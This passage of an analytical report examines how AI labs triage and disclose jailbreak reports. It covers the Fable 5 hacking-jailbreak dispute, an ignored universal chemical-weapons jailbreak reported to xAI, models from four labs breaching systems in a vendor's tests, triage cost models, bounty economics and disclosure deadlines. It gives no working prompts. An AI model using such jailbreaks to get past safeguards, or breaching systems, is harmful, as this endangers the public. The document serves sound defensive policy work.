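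The test only partly answers the officials' concern. It shows that the outputs in the report gave attackers nothing new, but not what the same technique would have produced on harder code, where weaker models fail and a Mythos-class model succeeds. Testers could find out by applying the technique to flaws that weaker models consistently miss. If Fable 5 missed them too, the officials' claim that the jailbreak unlocked its full abilities would look wrong. If it found them, Anthropic's comparison would have been falsely reassuring. Neither side appears to have published such a test.

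Moussouris, who offers the closest thing to an outside assessment, argues that the researchers had simply asked for help that defenders need every day with finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix. Kahn notes that an attacker could use the same process to find flaws, since the model has to locate a flaw before it can repair it. Both are right, which is why hacking-related jailbreaks are so hard to grade from the output alone.

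Anthropic picked her and gave her the report, although she says in an Atlantic article, quoted by Willison (2026), that the company isn't paying her. She also signed an open letter against the controls, and had spent years renegotiating earlier export rules that threatened defensive security work. Her technical description is valuable because she had read the report and most commentators hadn't, but her conclusion that the order was misguided is best treated as the opinion of an expert with a long-held position.

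Officials apparently gave her opinion little weight. Kahn cites a report that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat" and that consulting her may have made matters worse. Her perceived politics are a poor reason to ignore a technical argument, but a lab could avoid the problem by agreeing with the government on a few outside reviewers before a dispute starts, when neither side knows whom a ruling will favour.

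Amazon has said the least, with its spokesperson telling reporters only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models, so it had good reason to want Fable 5 to succeed. This makes it more likely that Amazon sincerely thought the finding mattered, but it doesn't show that the finding was serious. Sources told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy also stressed to Bessent his worry about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models. If so, his case for restricting Fable 5 alone was weaker than the outcome suggests.

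### What the fix cost

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after nearly three weeks offline. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that, in exchange, the company promised to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and help write standards for later models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The reversal therefore doesn't prove that officials had overrated the jailbreak, or that the fix had removed a serious danger.

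The fix was a classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company says the remaining cases may yield only information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic also says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, but their assessment is reported only in Anthropic's words. Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that her company's testers had helped improve the protections and believed these protections further reduced the risk of misuse. She gave no figures and didn't say how serious the original jailbreak had been.

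Anthropic hasn't said how many more harmless requests the classifier flags. Before the fix, Moussouris wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she says that this is what happened, and that most of the organisations most in need of help will never qualify for Mythos. If the 99% figure is right, the technique can be blocked, contrary to what she suggested, but she was probably right that blocking it would hinder defenders. A count of harmless requests flagged before and after the change would show how much, and only Anthropic can easily make it.

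If Anthropic judged the severity correctly, the government made a false acceptance. Every user lost the model for nearly three weeks, and programmers still get extra refusals because of a jailbreak that would presumably count as informational on the severity scale Anthropic drafted afterwards. If the officials were right, Anthropic came close to a false rejection, and the extra refusals are a side effect of fixing a real vulnerability. The public evidence favours Anthropic's assessment of the outputs in the report, but what else the technique can do remains uncertain.

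A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access, "rather than dismissing as isolated". Anthropic's side disputes that it dismissed anyone's concerns. Either way, a lab that rates a report as minor should be ready to justify the rating to an alarmed official the same day. One page would be enough if it listed what the technique produced, which weaker models produced the same thing, and what staff hadn't yet tested. Anthropic had its main conclusion by the evening of 12 June but didn't publish the list of models until 18 days later, though it may well have given officials the details privately before then.

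### A report that drew only an automatic reply

The opposite problem seems to have occurred at xAI, now SpaceXAI. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the company and attached screenshots of several very harmful answers, with redacted evidence of chemical weapon instructions. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that he had received only an automated response.

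This account comes from the reporter, who is campaigning for better disclosure rules. Staff may have read his email and blocked the jailbreak without telling him, or concluded that the chemistry was wrong. Redacted screenshots are also weak evidence, since a reviewer can't use them to rerun the jailbreak or check the missing steps. But a reviewer could have asked for the exact prompt and the date, then looked for the conversation in the company's logs. The claim was grave enough to justify asking even if it seemed unlikely to be true. If nobody asked, triage failed whether or not the jailbreak worked.

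Barton-Cooper's report appeared much more serious than Amazon's. It concerned a universal jailbreak and a weapon that could kill many people, while Amazon's concerned a narrow technique and code with mostly known or planted flaws. Yet Amazon's report reached the Treasury secretary within days. Jassy could raise his concerns with the White House, while Barton-Cooper had only an email address to write to. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but a lab could easily test for one by taking a few serious reports from well-known companies, removing the names, and checking whether the staff who handle its ordinary inbox would have given them the same priority.

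Overreactions to jailbreak reports are also more visible to the public than wrongly dismissed reports. Millions of people can notice when a lab withdraws a model. If xAI wrongly ignored a working jailbreak, outsiders might learn of the harm only if an attacker used it and investigators traced the attack back to the model. Public cases will therefore tend to include the overreactions and miss many of the wrongly dismissed reports. A lab that wants to find its own could start with last year's reports that got only an automatic reply, and test the most serious ones again.

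## Models of error costs and reviewing capacity

Labs don't have enough staff to check every report fully, so they have to decide how likely it must be that a report is real and serious before anyone spends hours on it. That threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

### The escalation threshold

Let p be the probability that a report is real and serious, L_false the cost of a false acceptance, and L_miss the cost of a false rejection. If staff escalate the report, they are wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × L_false. If they close it, the expected cost is p × L_miss. Escalating is cheaper when p × L_miss is greater than (1 − p) × L_false, which rearranges to:

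p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

If missing a real jailbreak is as bad as escalating a false report, staff should escalate any report that is more likely than not to be real. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold is a probability of 1/101, or about 1%, so staff should escalate a report even when they are 98% sure it is wrong.

This kind of rule belongs to cost-sensitive learning, the study of decisions in which some mistakes cost more than others. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows how to avoid setting economically incoherent costs. In triage, it is easy to make this mistake by forgetting that a check takes staff time even when the report is true. L_miss should therefore be the harm that a check would prevent, minus the cost of the check. Suppose a check costs $300 and would prevent $30,000 of harm if the report is real. Then L_false is $300, L_miss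 is $29,700, and the threshold is 1%, which is the cost of the check divided by the harm it would prevent.

Shipping a fix needs a separate threshold from checking a report, because a fix costs much more. A lab can sensibly check almost any report and still be slow to change its product. A new classifier that blocks harmless requests hurts users whether or not the report was right. If that harm is valued at $20,000, the lab should be at least 67% sure the jailbreak works before shipping the fix. At $50,000, the lab shouldn't ship it even when certain, because the fix would do more harm than the jailbreak.

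At the checking stage, L_false consists of staff time and the delay to other reports. If the lab rushes out a fix, it also includes engineering work, wrongly blocked users and lost customers. The Fable 5 suspension is the extreme case, because the model had, by Anthropic's account, been deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

L_miss is the harm attackers could do with the jailbreak, multiplied by the chance that they find and use it before the lab blocks it for some other reason. Anything they could get from weaker models doesn't count. The lab should also include the harm from losing the reporter, who may publish in frustration or not report the next jailbreak.

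In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic, though it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. The blocked requests went to a less capable model, so a wrong block was less disruptive to users than a refusal would have been. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. Two months after launch, it reported that biology-related blocks had fallen by about 85% in its tests.

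The harm from a hasty fix therefore depends on how long the lab leaves it in its first, crude form. If a fix wrongly blocks 10,000 requests a day for 50 days, the total is 500,000. If the lab cuts the daily number by 85% after ten days, the total is 160,000. A lab that reliably refines its fixes can reasonably ship them on weaker evidence.

The threshold is less useful when L_miss is enormous. If a missed jailbreak could contribute to mass deaths, almost any report that mentions a pathogen clears the threshold. Staff can't check all of these reports at once, so they need to rank them by the expected harm prevented per hour of checking. Suppose one report has a 2% chance of revealing a flaw that could do $1 million of harm and takes three hours to check. Another has a 50% chance of revealing a flaw that could do $10,000 of harm and takes one hour. Checking the first prevents about $6,700 of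 expected harm per hour and checking the second prevents $5,000, so the first should be checked sooner even though it is less likely to reveal a flaw.

### Screening 1,000 reports

Most labs will want a quick screen before the full check. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive, of which 50 are valid, and for simplicity all 50 are serious. The screen passes 90% of the valid reports and 20% of the invalid ones:

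| | Valid | Invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| Rejected | 5 | 760 | 765 |

The screen cuts checking time from 3,000 hours to 705, assuming each report takes three hours to check, though only 19% of the reports that pass are real. Staff spend about 16 hours checking reports per real jailbreak found, compared with 60 if they had checked everything.

The screen misses five real jailbreaks among the 765 reports it rejects. Finding one of them by checking the rejects would take 153 checks on average, or 459 hours. If avoiding the harm from a missed jailbreak is worth less than that much reviewing time, the lab should leave the rejects unchecked. Otherwise, it should use the screen only to decide which reports to read first, not to reject any.

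This conclusion depends heavily on how good the incoming reports are. If 200 of the 1,000 are valid and the screen makes errors at the same rates, it passes 340 reports, of which 53% are valid. The 660 rejected reports include 20 valid ones, or 3%, which is well above a 1% threshold. A lab whose reports improve as much as curl's did should therefore loosen its screen, even though its staff will be busier and may want to tighten it.

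The screen's errors probably won't be random. Software trained on past decisions may do well on familiar tricks and miss a new one, so the five lost reports could include the only universal jailbreak. The simplest protection is to let any report that claims catastrophic harm skip the screen. If 40 of the 1,000 reports make that claim, checking all of them adds at most 120 hours.

### When an audit of rejected reports pays

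The example assumes that the screen misses five real jailbreaks. A real lab would know only that 235 reports passed and that 45 of them were real. Those counts fit a screen that missed five valid reports, but they also fit one that missed 45 out of 90. The lab can't tell which from the reports that passed, so it has to review some of the rejected ones.

Suppose the lab fully checks 100 of the 765 reports, chosen at random, which takes 300 hours. If it finds three or more real jailbreaks, it checks the rest. That happens about 2% of the time with the good screen and about 95% of the time with the bad one.

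To see whether the audit pays, suppose each real jailbreak found is worth 100 checks, or 300 staff hours, and the lab thinks there is a 10% chance that its screen is bad. These are the net gains in staff hours:

| Policy | Good screen | Bad screen | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave all rejects closed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check all 765 | −795 | +11,205 | +405 |
| Audit 100, then decide | about −130 | about +10,650 | about +950 |

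If the screen is good, the audit is a small net loss, because it takes 300 hours and finds less than one real jailbreak on average. It is worth doing because it can reveal that the screen is bad. On these numbers, the audit is better than leaving everything closed if the lab thinks the chance of a bad screen is above about 1%, and few labs could honestly put the chance lower than that for a screen they had never audited.

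An audit makes less sense if the lab wouldn't act on the result. It can also be falsely reassuring when jailbreaks work only some of the time. If a full check catches only 80% of real jailbreaks, the audit will understate the number of misses by a fifth. 100 checks also provide little information about rare disasters, so it is better to check every rejected report of catastrophic harm and sample from the rest.

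### Why a nearly full team is slow

A team with 705 hours available may still fall behind on the 235 reports that passed the screen, because reports arrive unevenly and some checks take much longer than others. Staff can't use idle hours on a slow day to check reports that arrive later.

The simplest queueing model treats the team as a single unit that checks one report at a time, in order of arrival. Arrivals are random and the length of each check varies randomly around an average. The mean time from a report's arrival to the end of its check is then:

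mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

For a team that can handle 50 reports a day, the model gives these results:

| Arrivals per day | Mean time per report | Reports in hand | Total delay one extra report causes to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1 day | 4 | 0.4 day |
| 47.5 | 0.4 day | 19 | 7.6 days |
| 49 | 1 day | 49 | 49 days |

When arrivals rise by less than a quarter, from 40 to 49 a day, the mean time rises tenfold. The last column adds up the delay to every other report, which is why L_false rises with the arrival rate. At 40 arrivals a day, a pointless check wastes the time it takes but adds little delay for other reporters, while at 49 it makes them wait a combined 49 days longer. A busy lab therefore has reason to raise its threshold for ordinary reports, though adding capacity is usually better. If the team facing 49 arrivals could handle 55 reports a day instead of 50,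 the mean time would fall from one day to about four hours.

These are long-run averages. At 49 arrivals a day the queue takes months to reach them, so a team that has just become this busy may think it is keeping up. Real reports also come in bursts, for example after a model release, which makes waits longer than the queueing model predicts.

If 50 or more reports arrive each day, the backlog grows without limit. With 60 a day, it would reach 1,500 reports after five months, and a new report would wait 30 days. Such a delay could lead to lost evidence as well as annoy reporters. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, partly to research and mitigate jailbreaks. If a lab deletes its logs after 30 days, staff who open a report after that cannot look up the original conversation.

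A priority lane lets severe claims go ahead of everything except the check already under way. This is what it does for a team with 49 arrivals a day, if all checks take equally long on average:

| Reports in the severe lane per day | Mean time, severe lane | Mean time, all others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 day | 1.1 days |
| 25 | 0.06 day | 2 days |
| 45 | 0.22 day | 9.8 days |

With five severe claims a day, the lane is worthwhile because it cuts the time those reports take from a full day to 0.04 day, while the others take about 11% longer. But if reporters can get into the lane just by ticking a box, most of them soon will. Once 45 of the 49 are in it, severe claims take five times as long as they did with only five in the lane, and reporters who honestly call their findings minor wait almost ten days. Someone at the lab should therefore spend a few minutes confirming that each claim belongs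 in the lane.

Severe claims also tend to need more attempts and more expert graders. If each took twice as long as an ordinary check, five severe claims a day would raise the total workload to 108% of capacity. The severe lane would still move quickly, so a manager who watched only that lane would miss the ordinary backlog growing every day.

### How rules change what people send

Screens and priority lanes deal with reports after they arrive, but a programme's rules also affect how carefully people check their findings beforehand and whether they take part at all. Laszka and colleagues model a reporter who divides her time between finding possible flaws and checking that they are real. In their numerical examples, 20% of her discoveries are valid. The company pays only for valid reports and doesn't penalise invalid ones.

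Her best strategy is to validate nothing and send everything. Validation takes time and never increases her pay, because an unchecked report of a real flaw earns the same bounty. Laszka and colleagues compare three remedies:

- An accuracy threshold admits only reporters whose share of valid reports is high enough.
- A rate limit caps how many reports each person can send.
- A "validation reward" raises the bounty but deducts money for each invalid report.

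When every reporter was good at validating, the accuracy threshold and the validation reward each increased the company's net benefit by about 70%, and the rate limit increased it by 55%. With a mix of good and poor validators, the largest possible gains were 52% for the validation reward, 31% for the accuracy threshold and 13% for the rate limit. The validation reward did best because it let each reporter decide how much validation was worth doing, instead of holding everyone to the same standard. The rate limit was also risky, since a cap that was slightly too tight could leave the company worse off than with no rule. If bounties were too low, none of the remedies helped, and strict rules could stop people from searching.

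These percentages come from invented parameters, such as a valid report being worth ten times the cost of processing one, so the ranking of the remedies is more believable than the exact gains. The model also treats all valid reports as equally valuable, so it can't measure the harm done by driving away the one person who has found a universal jailbreak.

Deductions would be hard to apply fairly to jailbreaks, because an honest reporter would lose money whenever an intermittent jailbreak failed in the lab's test. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes a gentler version at the bounty platform Cantina, which takes a deposit with each submission, keeps it for spam and low-effort AI reports, and refunds it when it rejects a good-faith report. Even a deposit would put off some people, especially in a programme that pays nothing, like Anthropic's open one for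 hacking jailbreaks.

### Does a bounty pay for itself?

*Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) models a race between ethical experts and criminal attackers to find the same severe flaws. The company first chooses a release date and its bounties. Only the first person to find a flaw gains anything. Each person's chance of winning depends on how hard she searches compared with her rivals, and searching harder costs her more.

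A larger bounty makes the ethical experts search harder, so they beat the attackers more often. The company pays more in bounties but suffers fewer attacks. Gal-Or and colleagues prove that a bounty programme increases the company's expected profit whenever their conditions for one hold. The best bounty for severe flaws rises with the damage an attack would do and with what attackers stand to gain. It falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar's worth of recognition that reporters earn. If an indefinite NDA prevents reporters from taking credit, the lab must therefore offer larger rewards or accept fewer reports.

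A second result is that when a company chooses how many experts to invite to a private programme, the best number is always smaller than the number of attackers, and about half of it for large groups. Inviting more people lowers each one's chance of winning, so each searches less. This supports keeping invitation-only bounties small, but a lab rarely knows how many attackers it faces.

The main profit result leaves out most of the triage problem because its equations assume that reports cost nothing to process, though Gal-Or and colleagues discuss how low-quality and duplicate reports could clog a real programme. They note that a company with fixed running costs should start a bounty only if the gain exceeds those costs. Their model predicts that a company with a bounty will release its software earlier, but they warn that this may not happen if the company is slow to triage reports and deploy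 fixes. A lab shouldn't treat a bounty with a long backlog as a reason to cut testing short.

These models show how false rejections could weaken a programme. If a lab wrongly downgrades severe flaws with probability φ, a reporter expects only (1 − φ) of the advertised reward. With an error rate of 20%, a $50,000 bounty is worth $40,000 to her, and the lab would have to advertise $62,500 to restore the original incentive. Otherwise, fewer people would search for severe jailbreaks, and the lab could not detect this effect by looking at any single case.

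The race fits jailbreaks less well than it fits software. Gal-Or and colleagues assume that an attack usually alerts the company, which then closes the hole to other attackers. Someone who uses a jailbreak in her own chat may alert nobody, and many people can use the same technique. An early report is therefore more valuable than in the model. But a lab may not be able to block the jailbreak completely, so it may get less from each report it pays for.

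### When barriers to spam cost more than they save

Oyama and colleagues add to an earlier version of this race a cost for processing reports and a cost that reporters must bear to take part. They call the second cost friction, and it represents deposits, identity checks, submission caps and demands for working demonstrations. Attackers never submit reports, so they bear almost none of this friction.

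More friction drives some ethical experts away, which saves the company money on triage and bounties but lets attackers win more races. In the main example, a rise in friction cuts the number of experts from 25.8 to 8.8. If reports cost nothing to process, this raises the company's cost by 1.18 units, from a starting cost of 13.1. As the processing burden rises, the savings grow while the extra damage stays the same, so above a burden of about 0.211 the added friction leaves the company better off. This threshold can't be read as a dollar amount because it combines the cost of handling a report with how many reports a given amount of searching produces.

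Oyama and colleagues found a break-even point in all 14 sets of parameters they tried, though in five of them the higher friction drove every expert away. The break-even point fell to 0.118 when an attack did 10 units of damage instead of 30, and rose to 0.849 when it did 100. Companies with the most to lose from an attack therefore have the least reason to put up barriers. This suggests that a lab should be more willing to put barriers in front of reports about rude answers than reports about weapons.

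The results also depend on the company keeping its bounty fixed. If it can adjust the bounty whenever the rules change, friction never helps in the main example, because the company could reduce reports by the same amount by paying less.

The model's most serious limitation is that it contains no low-quality reports, so it leaves out the benefit of stopping spam, which is why real platforms introduced these rules. It also assumes that a worthless report takes as long to process as a real one. Oyama and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The model is good evidence that barriers have a hidden downside, but it can't show whether a particular barrier is worth having.

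They reasonably conclude that a filter that removes only worthless reports beats one that burdens everybody, provided it rarely rejects good ones. Such filters are hard to build. They cite the security company GitGuardian, which said triage staff had closed its reports of leaked private keys for lack of proof that would have required an actual attack. A lab could make the same mistake by refusing to look at a weapons jailbreak until the reporter had extracted the full instructions.

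In the model, a harmful rule can also look successful. With fewer rivals, each remaining expert's chance of being first to a flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, while the group as a whole finds less. A lab that introduces a barrier should therefore watch the total number of serious jailbreaks reported, since the average per reporter may improve just because fewer people are competing.

In Oyama and colleagues' test, a rule has definitely helped if the money it saves exceeds the damage one attack would do multiplied by the number of valid severe reports lost. Suppose that in a year a new rule saves a lab $200,000 and valid severe reports fall from ten to six. The rule helped if an attack using one of the lost jailbreaks would do less than $50,000 of damage. If it would do more, the test is inconclusive, because attackers may never find some of the four lost jailbreaks.

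How often other people would find the same flaw is very uncertain in software too. Oyama and colleagues cite estimates from RAND, a research institute, that someone else independently finds under 1% of flaws within 90 days and about 40% within 14 years. Jailbreaks could well spread faster, since finding one may need only a chat window, but the models can't be used to estimate how much faster.

### The missing inputs

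Anthropic's posts about Fable 5 don't give the number of jailbreak reports, the share that were valid or the time each check took, and no other lab seems to have published a full set of these figures. All the examples above therefore use made-up inputs. Changing them can reverse the advice:

| Input | Value in the examples | How the advice changes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reports that are valid and serious | 5% | At 20%, the screen's rejects are worth checking |
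| Harm from a miss | 100 checks | Above 153 checks, the screen shouldn't reject anything |
| Time per check | 3 hours | At 6 hours, with the same harm from a miss, the threshold doubles to about 2% |
| Valid reports the screen rejects | 10%, or possibly 50% | If the lab knows the rate, it can skip the audit |
| Arrivals compared with capacity | 80% to 98% | At 100% or more, the backlog grows until the lab adds staff or turns reports away |
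| Harm to users from a fix | $20,000 or $50,000 | If a fix blocks almost no harmless requests, the lab can ship it on weak evidence |

A lab can measure most of these from its own records within a few months. The harm from a miss will remain a guess, especially for biology, so it makes sense to run the calculation with a low guess and a high one. If both give the same answer, the lab can act without deciding which guess is better. If they don't, staff should at least write down which guess they used, so that someone can revisit the closed reports if that guess turns out to be too low.

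## Response times: promises, records and legal deadlines

A lab can be slow to acknowledge a report, decide on it, mitigate the jailbreak or tell the public. Labs' published promises mostly cover acknowledgement, which is the easiest step to deliver and doesn't protect anyone from the jailbreak.

### What labs promise reporters

Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days, both in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) and in the May 2026 rules of its public bounty. Both documents direct jailbreak reports to an email address instead, and neither gives a response time for that address. For decisions and fixes, Anthropic promises bounty reporters only that it will act "promptly".

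OpenAI (2025) also aims to acknowledge security reports within three business days, but the policy excludes jailbreaks. When OpenAI announced its safety bounty, it gave no response time, even for the AI flaws it accepts. Google relies on buttons inside its products, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave got no acknowledgement when they used the thumbs-down button.

A target of three business days can allow a long delay. If a report arrives on the Friday evening before a Monday holiday, the lab can reply as late as Thursday. Fable 5 came out on a Tuesday and went offline that Friday. Even if Amazon had reported its jailbreak on release day, Anthropic could have met the target by acknowledging the report on the day the government acted.

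Anthropic's one promise about mitigation, made in June, is to immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class of jailbreaks "upon confirmation of severity". But it set no deadline for confirming severity, so a report could sit unread for two weeks without Anthropic breaking this promise. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to monitor key submission channels around the clock, which should shorten the wait if somebody on the night shift can test a jailbreak and grade the output. It promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and notify the relevant government officials, but again set no deadline.

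The written policies of AI companies more broadly look better. Piao and colleagues found that 65% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws gave a concrete timeline for responding to reports. Among policies that didn't mention AI, only 31% made any service commitment, and some of those were as vague as "as soon as possible". But companies with detailed policies are more likely both to mention AI and to promise a reply. And a timeline doesn't help someone reporting a jailbreak if the policy excludes jailbreaks.

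### How long responses actually take

No lab seems to have published its average time to acknowledge, judge or block a jailbreak. Software has better records, though they often cover only one stage.

Some of the most useful figures on response times come from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies'. In figures it published in 2022, vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Vendors had fixed 93% of the 376 flaws it had reported since 2019 under its standard deadline. Conditions favored quick fixes, since the reports came from well-known experts and the vendors knew that Project Zero would publish the flaws. Many more of the jailbreak reports that an AI lab receives are wrong or unclear.

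These are the times for some cases from software and AI, most of which came up earlier:

| Case | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Serious curl flaw, September 2026 | Report to confirmation | Hours |
| Project Zero's reports, 2021 | Report to fix | 52 days on average |
| Ordinary bugs that developers couldn't reproduce | How long the report stayed active | Median of 154 days |
| Other ordinary bugs | How long the report stayed active | Median of 40 days |
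| Amazon's Fable 5 jailbreak | Report to new classifier | Three weeks at most |
| Barton-Cooper's jailbreak report to xAI | Report to decision | No decision he knew of after about ten months |

The curl team could confirm its flaw quickly because the report included a complete demonstration. In the Fable 5 case, a lab built a classifier within weeks, but it was under extreme pressure, so the case is a poor guide to how long an ordinary jailbreak report would take. Piao and colleagues also mention that researchers had earlier told several companies that hidden characters could disrupt their commercial language systems. They got little response, and most of the companies didn't fix the problem at the time.

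Averages can also hide the worst delays. Suppose a lab decides 90 reports in two days each and leaves ten undecided for 100 days. If it averages only the decided reports, it can truthfully publish an average of two days. A report like Barton-Cooper's would never be counted. A lab should also publish the number and age of its undecided reports.

Public disclosure takes longer still, and labs that learn of a problem at the same time may disclose it at different times. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular, a company that tests AI models, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July that their models had breached systems during its tests. Irregular considered this one issue, but the four companies disclosed it separately, with Google last. The issue wasn't a jailbreak, but a jailbreak that works on four labs' models could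 easily be disclosed in the same way. The first lab to publish might then alert attackers to a technique that still works on the other three labs' models.

### What silence does to later reports

Bug hunters often complain about slow replies. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 hunters to list what mattered to them about bounties, had 159 rate those factors, and interviewed 24. Communication problems, such as unresponsive companies and disputes, were the biggest challenges. Piao and colleagues cite other research in which delayed responses, arguments over severity and limited feedback frustrated hunters.

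This is good evidence that silence annoys people, but much weaker evidence about how many reports it prevents. Annoyed hunters may keep reporting because the money is good, and Akgul and colleagues found that rewards were among the most important benefits. Someone who reports a jailbreak through an unpaid channel has less reason to put up with being ignored. Surveys of active hunters will also tend to miss those who have already given up.

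Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, write that many researchers who find flaws in AI systems don't report them, or tell only one of several affected developers. They blame a lack of legal protection and the absence of a system for distributing findings, so faster replies alone wouldn't solve the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that dissatisfied researchers may publish a flaw for attention, in retaliation or to force a quick fix. Their example is a researcher who publicly disclosed six flaws in Microsoft products. But they present those disclosures as a response to legal threats and broken commitments, which are worse than a slow reply.

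A lab could test whether silence discourages people from reporting again. It could send a short progress update after two weeks to a randomly chosen half of its ordinary reporters, then count how many people in each half report something else within a year. Comparing reporters who got quick decisions with those who didn't would be less reliable, because the slow cases are probably the difficult ones.

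### How software disclosure clocks work

Software researchers long ago stopped relying on vendors' goodwill. Many now set a disclosure deadline, counted from when the vendor receives the report. After the deadline, the researcher may publish whether or not there is a fix.

The CERT Coordination Center gives vendors 45 days before it publishes a flaw, to balance the public's need to know against the vendor's need for time to respond. It may publish earlier if attackers are using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard. Project Zero gives vendors 90 days. Since 2021, if the vendor fixes the flaw within that time, Project Zero has waited 30 days after the fix before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the update. In 2025 it began a trial of announcing the affected product and the deadline within a week of reporting a flaw, without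 explaining how the flaw works.

Publication appears to speed up fixes. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that a vendor was about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a flaw was public. Vendors also responded faster to more severe flaws. These results come from old software and can't show whether pressure would help with a jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix, but they suggest that deadlines do more than irritate vendors.

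AI is now shortening disclosure deadlines. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) covers flaws that the company finds in other people's software. From January 2027, Anthropic will cut its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest. It will keep its seven-day window for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. If a maintainer doesn't reply, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

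The older windows were based on the assumptions that people wrote fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug soon. Anthropic thinks neither still holds, because models can help write fixes and a bug that one model finds is increasingly likely to be found by another. If someone else has a hypothetical 2% chance each day of finding a flaw, the chance that somebody has found it is 13% after a week, 45% after 30 days and 84% after 90. At rates like that, a reporter who keeps quiet for 90 days is mostly keeping the flaw from defenders.

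Anthropic has not always enforced its own 90-day deadline for making flaws public. It admits that some high- and critical-severity flaws it reported are past the deadline and still not public, and it is giving their maintainers another 30 days. It also exempts from the deadline flaws that vendors can't fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure, and findings from its automated scanner that no person has reviewed.

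OpenAI allows itself more discretion. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) commits to no strict timelines for flaws it finds in others' software. OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's permission to publish, but may publish without it if, for example, attackers are exploiting the flaw or the vendor hasn't acted diligently.

Labs are even more cautious about disclosure when the flaws are in their own systems. Anthropic asks bounty reporters not to disclose anything until it gives written permission, and it sets no deadline for doing so. OpenAI asks reporters to wait until it has a fix or sufficient mitigation. A company that gives maintainers 30 days to fix a critical flaw in their software could reasonably accept some deadline for flaws in its own.

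### Why the clocks fit jailbreaks badly

Customers often have to install a software company's patches themselves, which can take weeks. A lab that runs its model on its own servers can turn on a new classifier for everybody at once. For a narrow jailbreak that a classifier can block, even 30 days may therefore be longer than the lab needs, and 90 would give attackers an unnecessarily long time to use it.

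For a jailbreak with no lasting fix, though, almost any deadline will expire while the technique still works. Users who learn of an unfixed software flaw can switch off the affected feature, but people who might be harmed by a weapon built with a jailbroken model's help can't protect themselves that way. Publishing the prompt might embarrass the lab into acting, but only by putting those people at risk.

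Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sets different rules for different flaws in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. For security vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks, it will generally wait no more than 60 days after telling the developer before publishing, unless both agree to an extension and the developer is making a good-faith effort. For most other behavioural flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to give any advance notice. It considers whether a fix is feasible and likely to be made in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public or just keep customers from choosing a safer product.

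Transluce counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, which it defines partly by the existence of a specific, feasible fix. A universal jailbreak that nobody can fix would seem to meet only half of that definition. An exception helps here, since Transluce may withhold dangerous details from the public indefinitely, particularly for systems that nobody can patch. It may also withhold some attack prompts so that it can later check whether the developer fixed the general problem or only blocked the reported examples.

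A sensible deadline for jailbreak reports could build on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal to let researchers describe their work in general terms after a set period. The reporter could also say when she reported the jailbreak and whether it still worked. Project Zero's early announcements already disclose that a flaw exists without giving its details. Such a notice would put pressure on the lab, though less than full publication would, and even a vague description might encourage attackers to look for the technique. A lab and a reporter could probably accept that risk for jailbreaks that help with hacking, but for those that help with biological weapons, the first notice might have to go only to government and the other affected labs.

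OpenAI has set public deadlines for disclosing a different kind of problem. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers cases in which OpenAI's staff flag unexpected or concerning behavior by its own models. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, the company will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, often involving other companies, will take longer, though OpenAI may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating.

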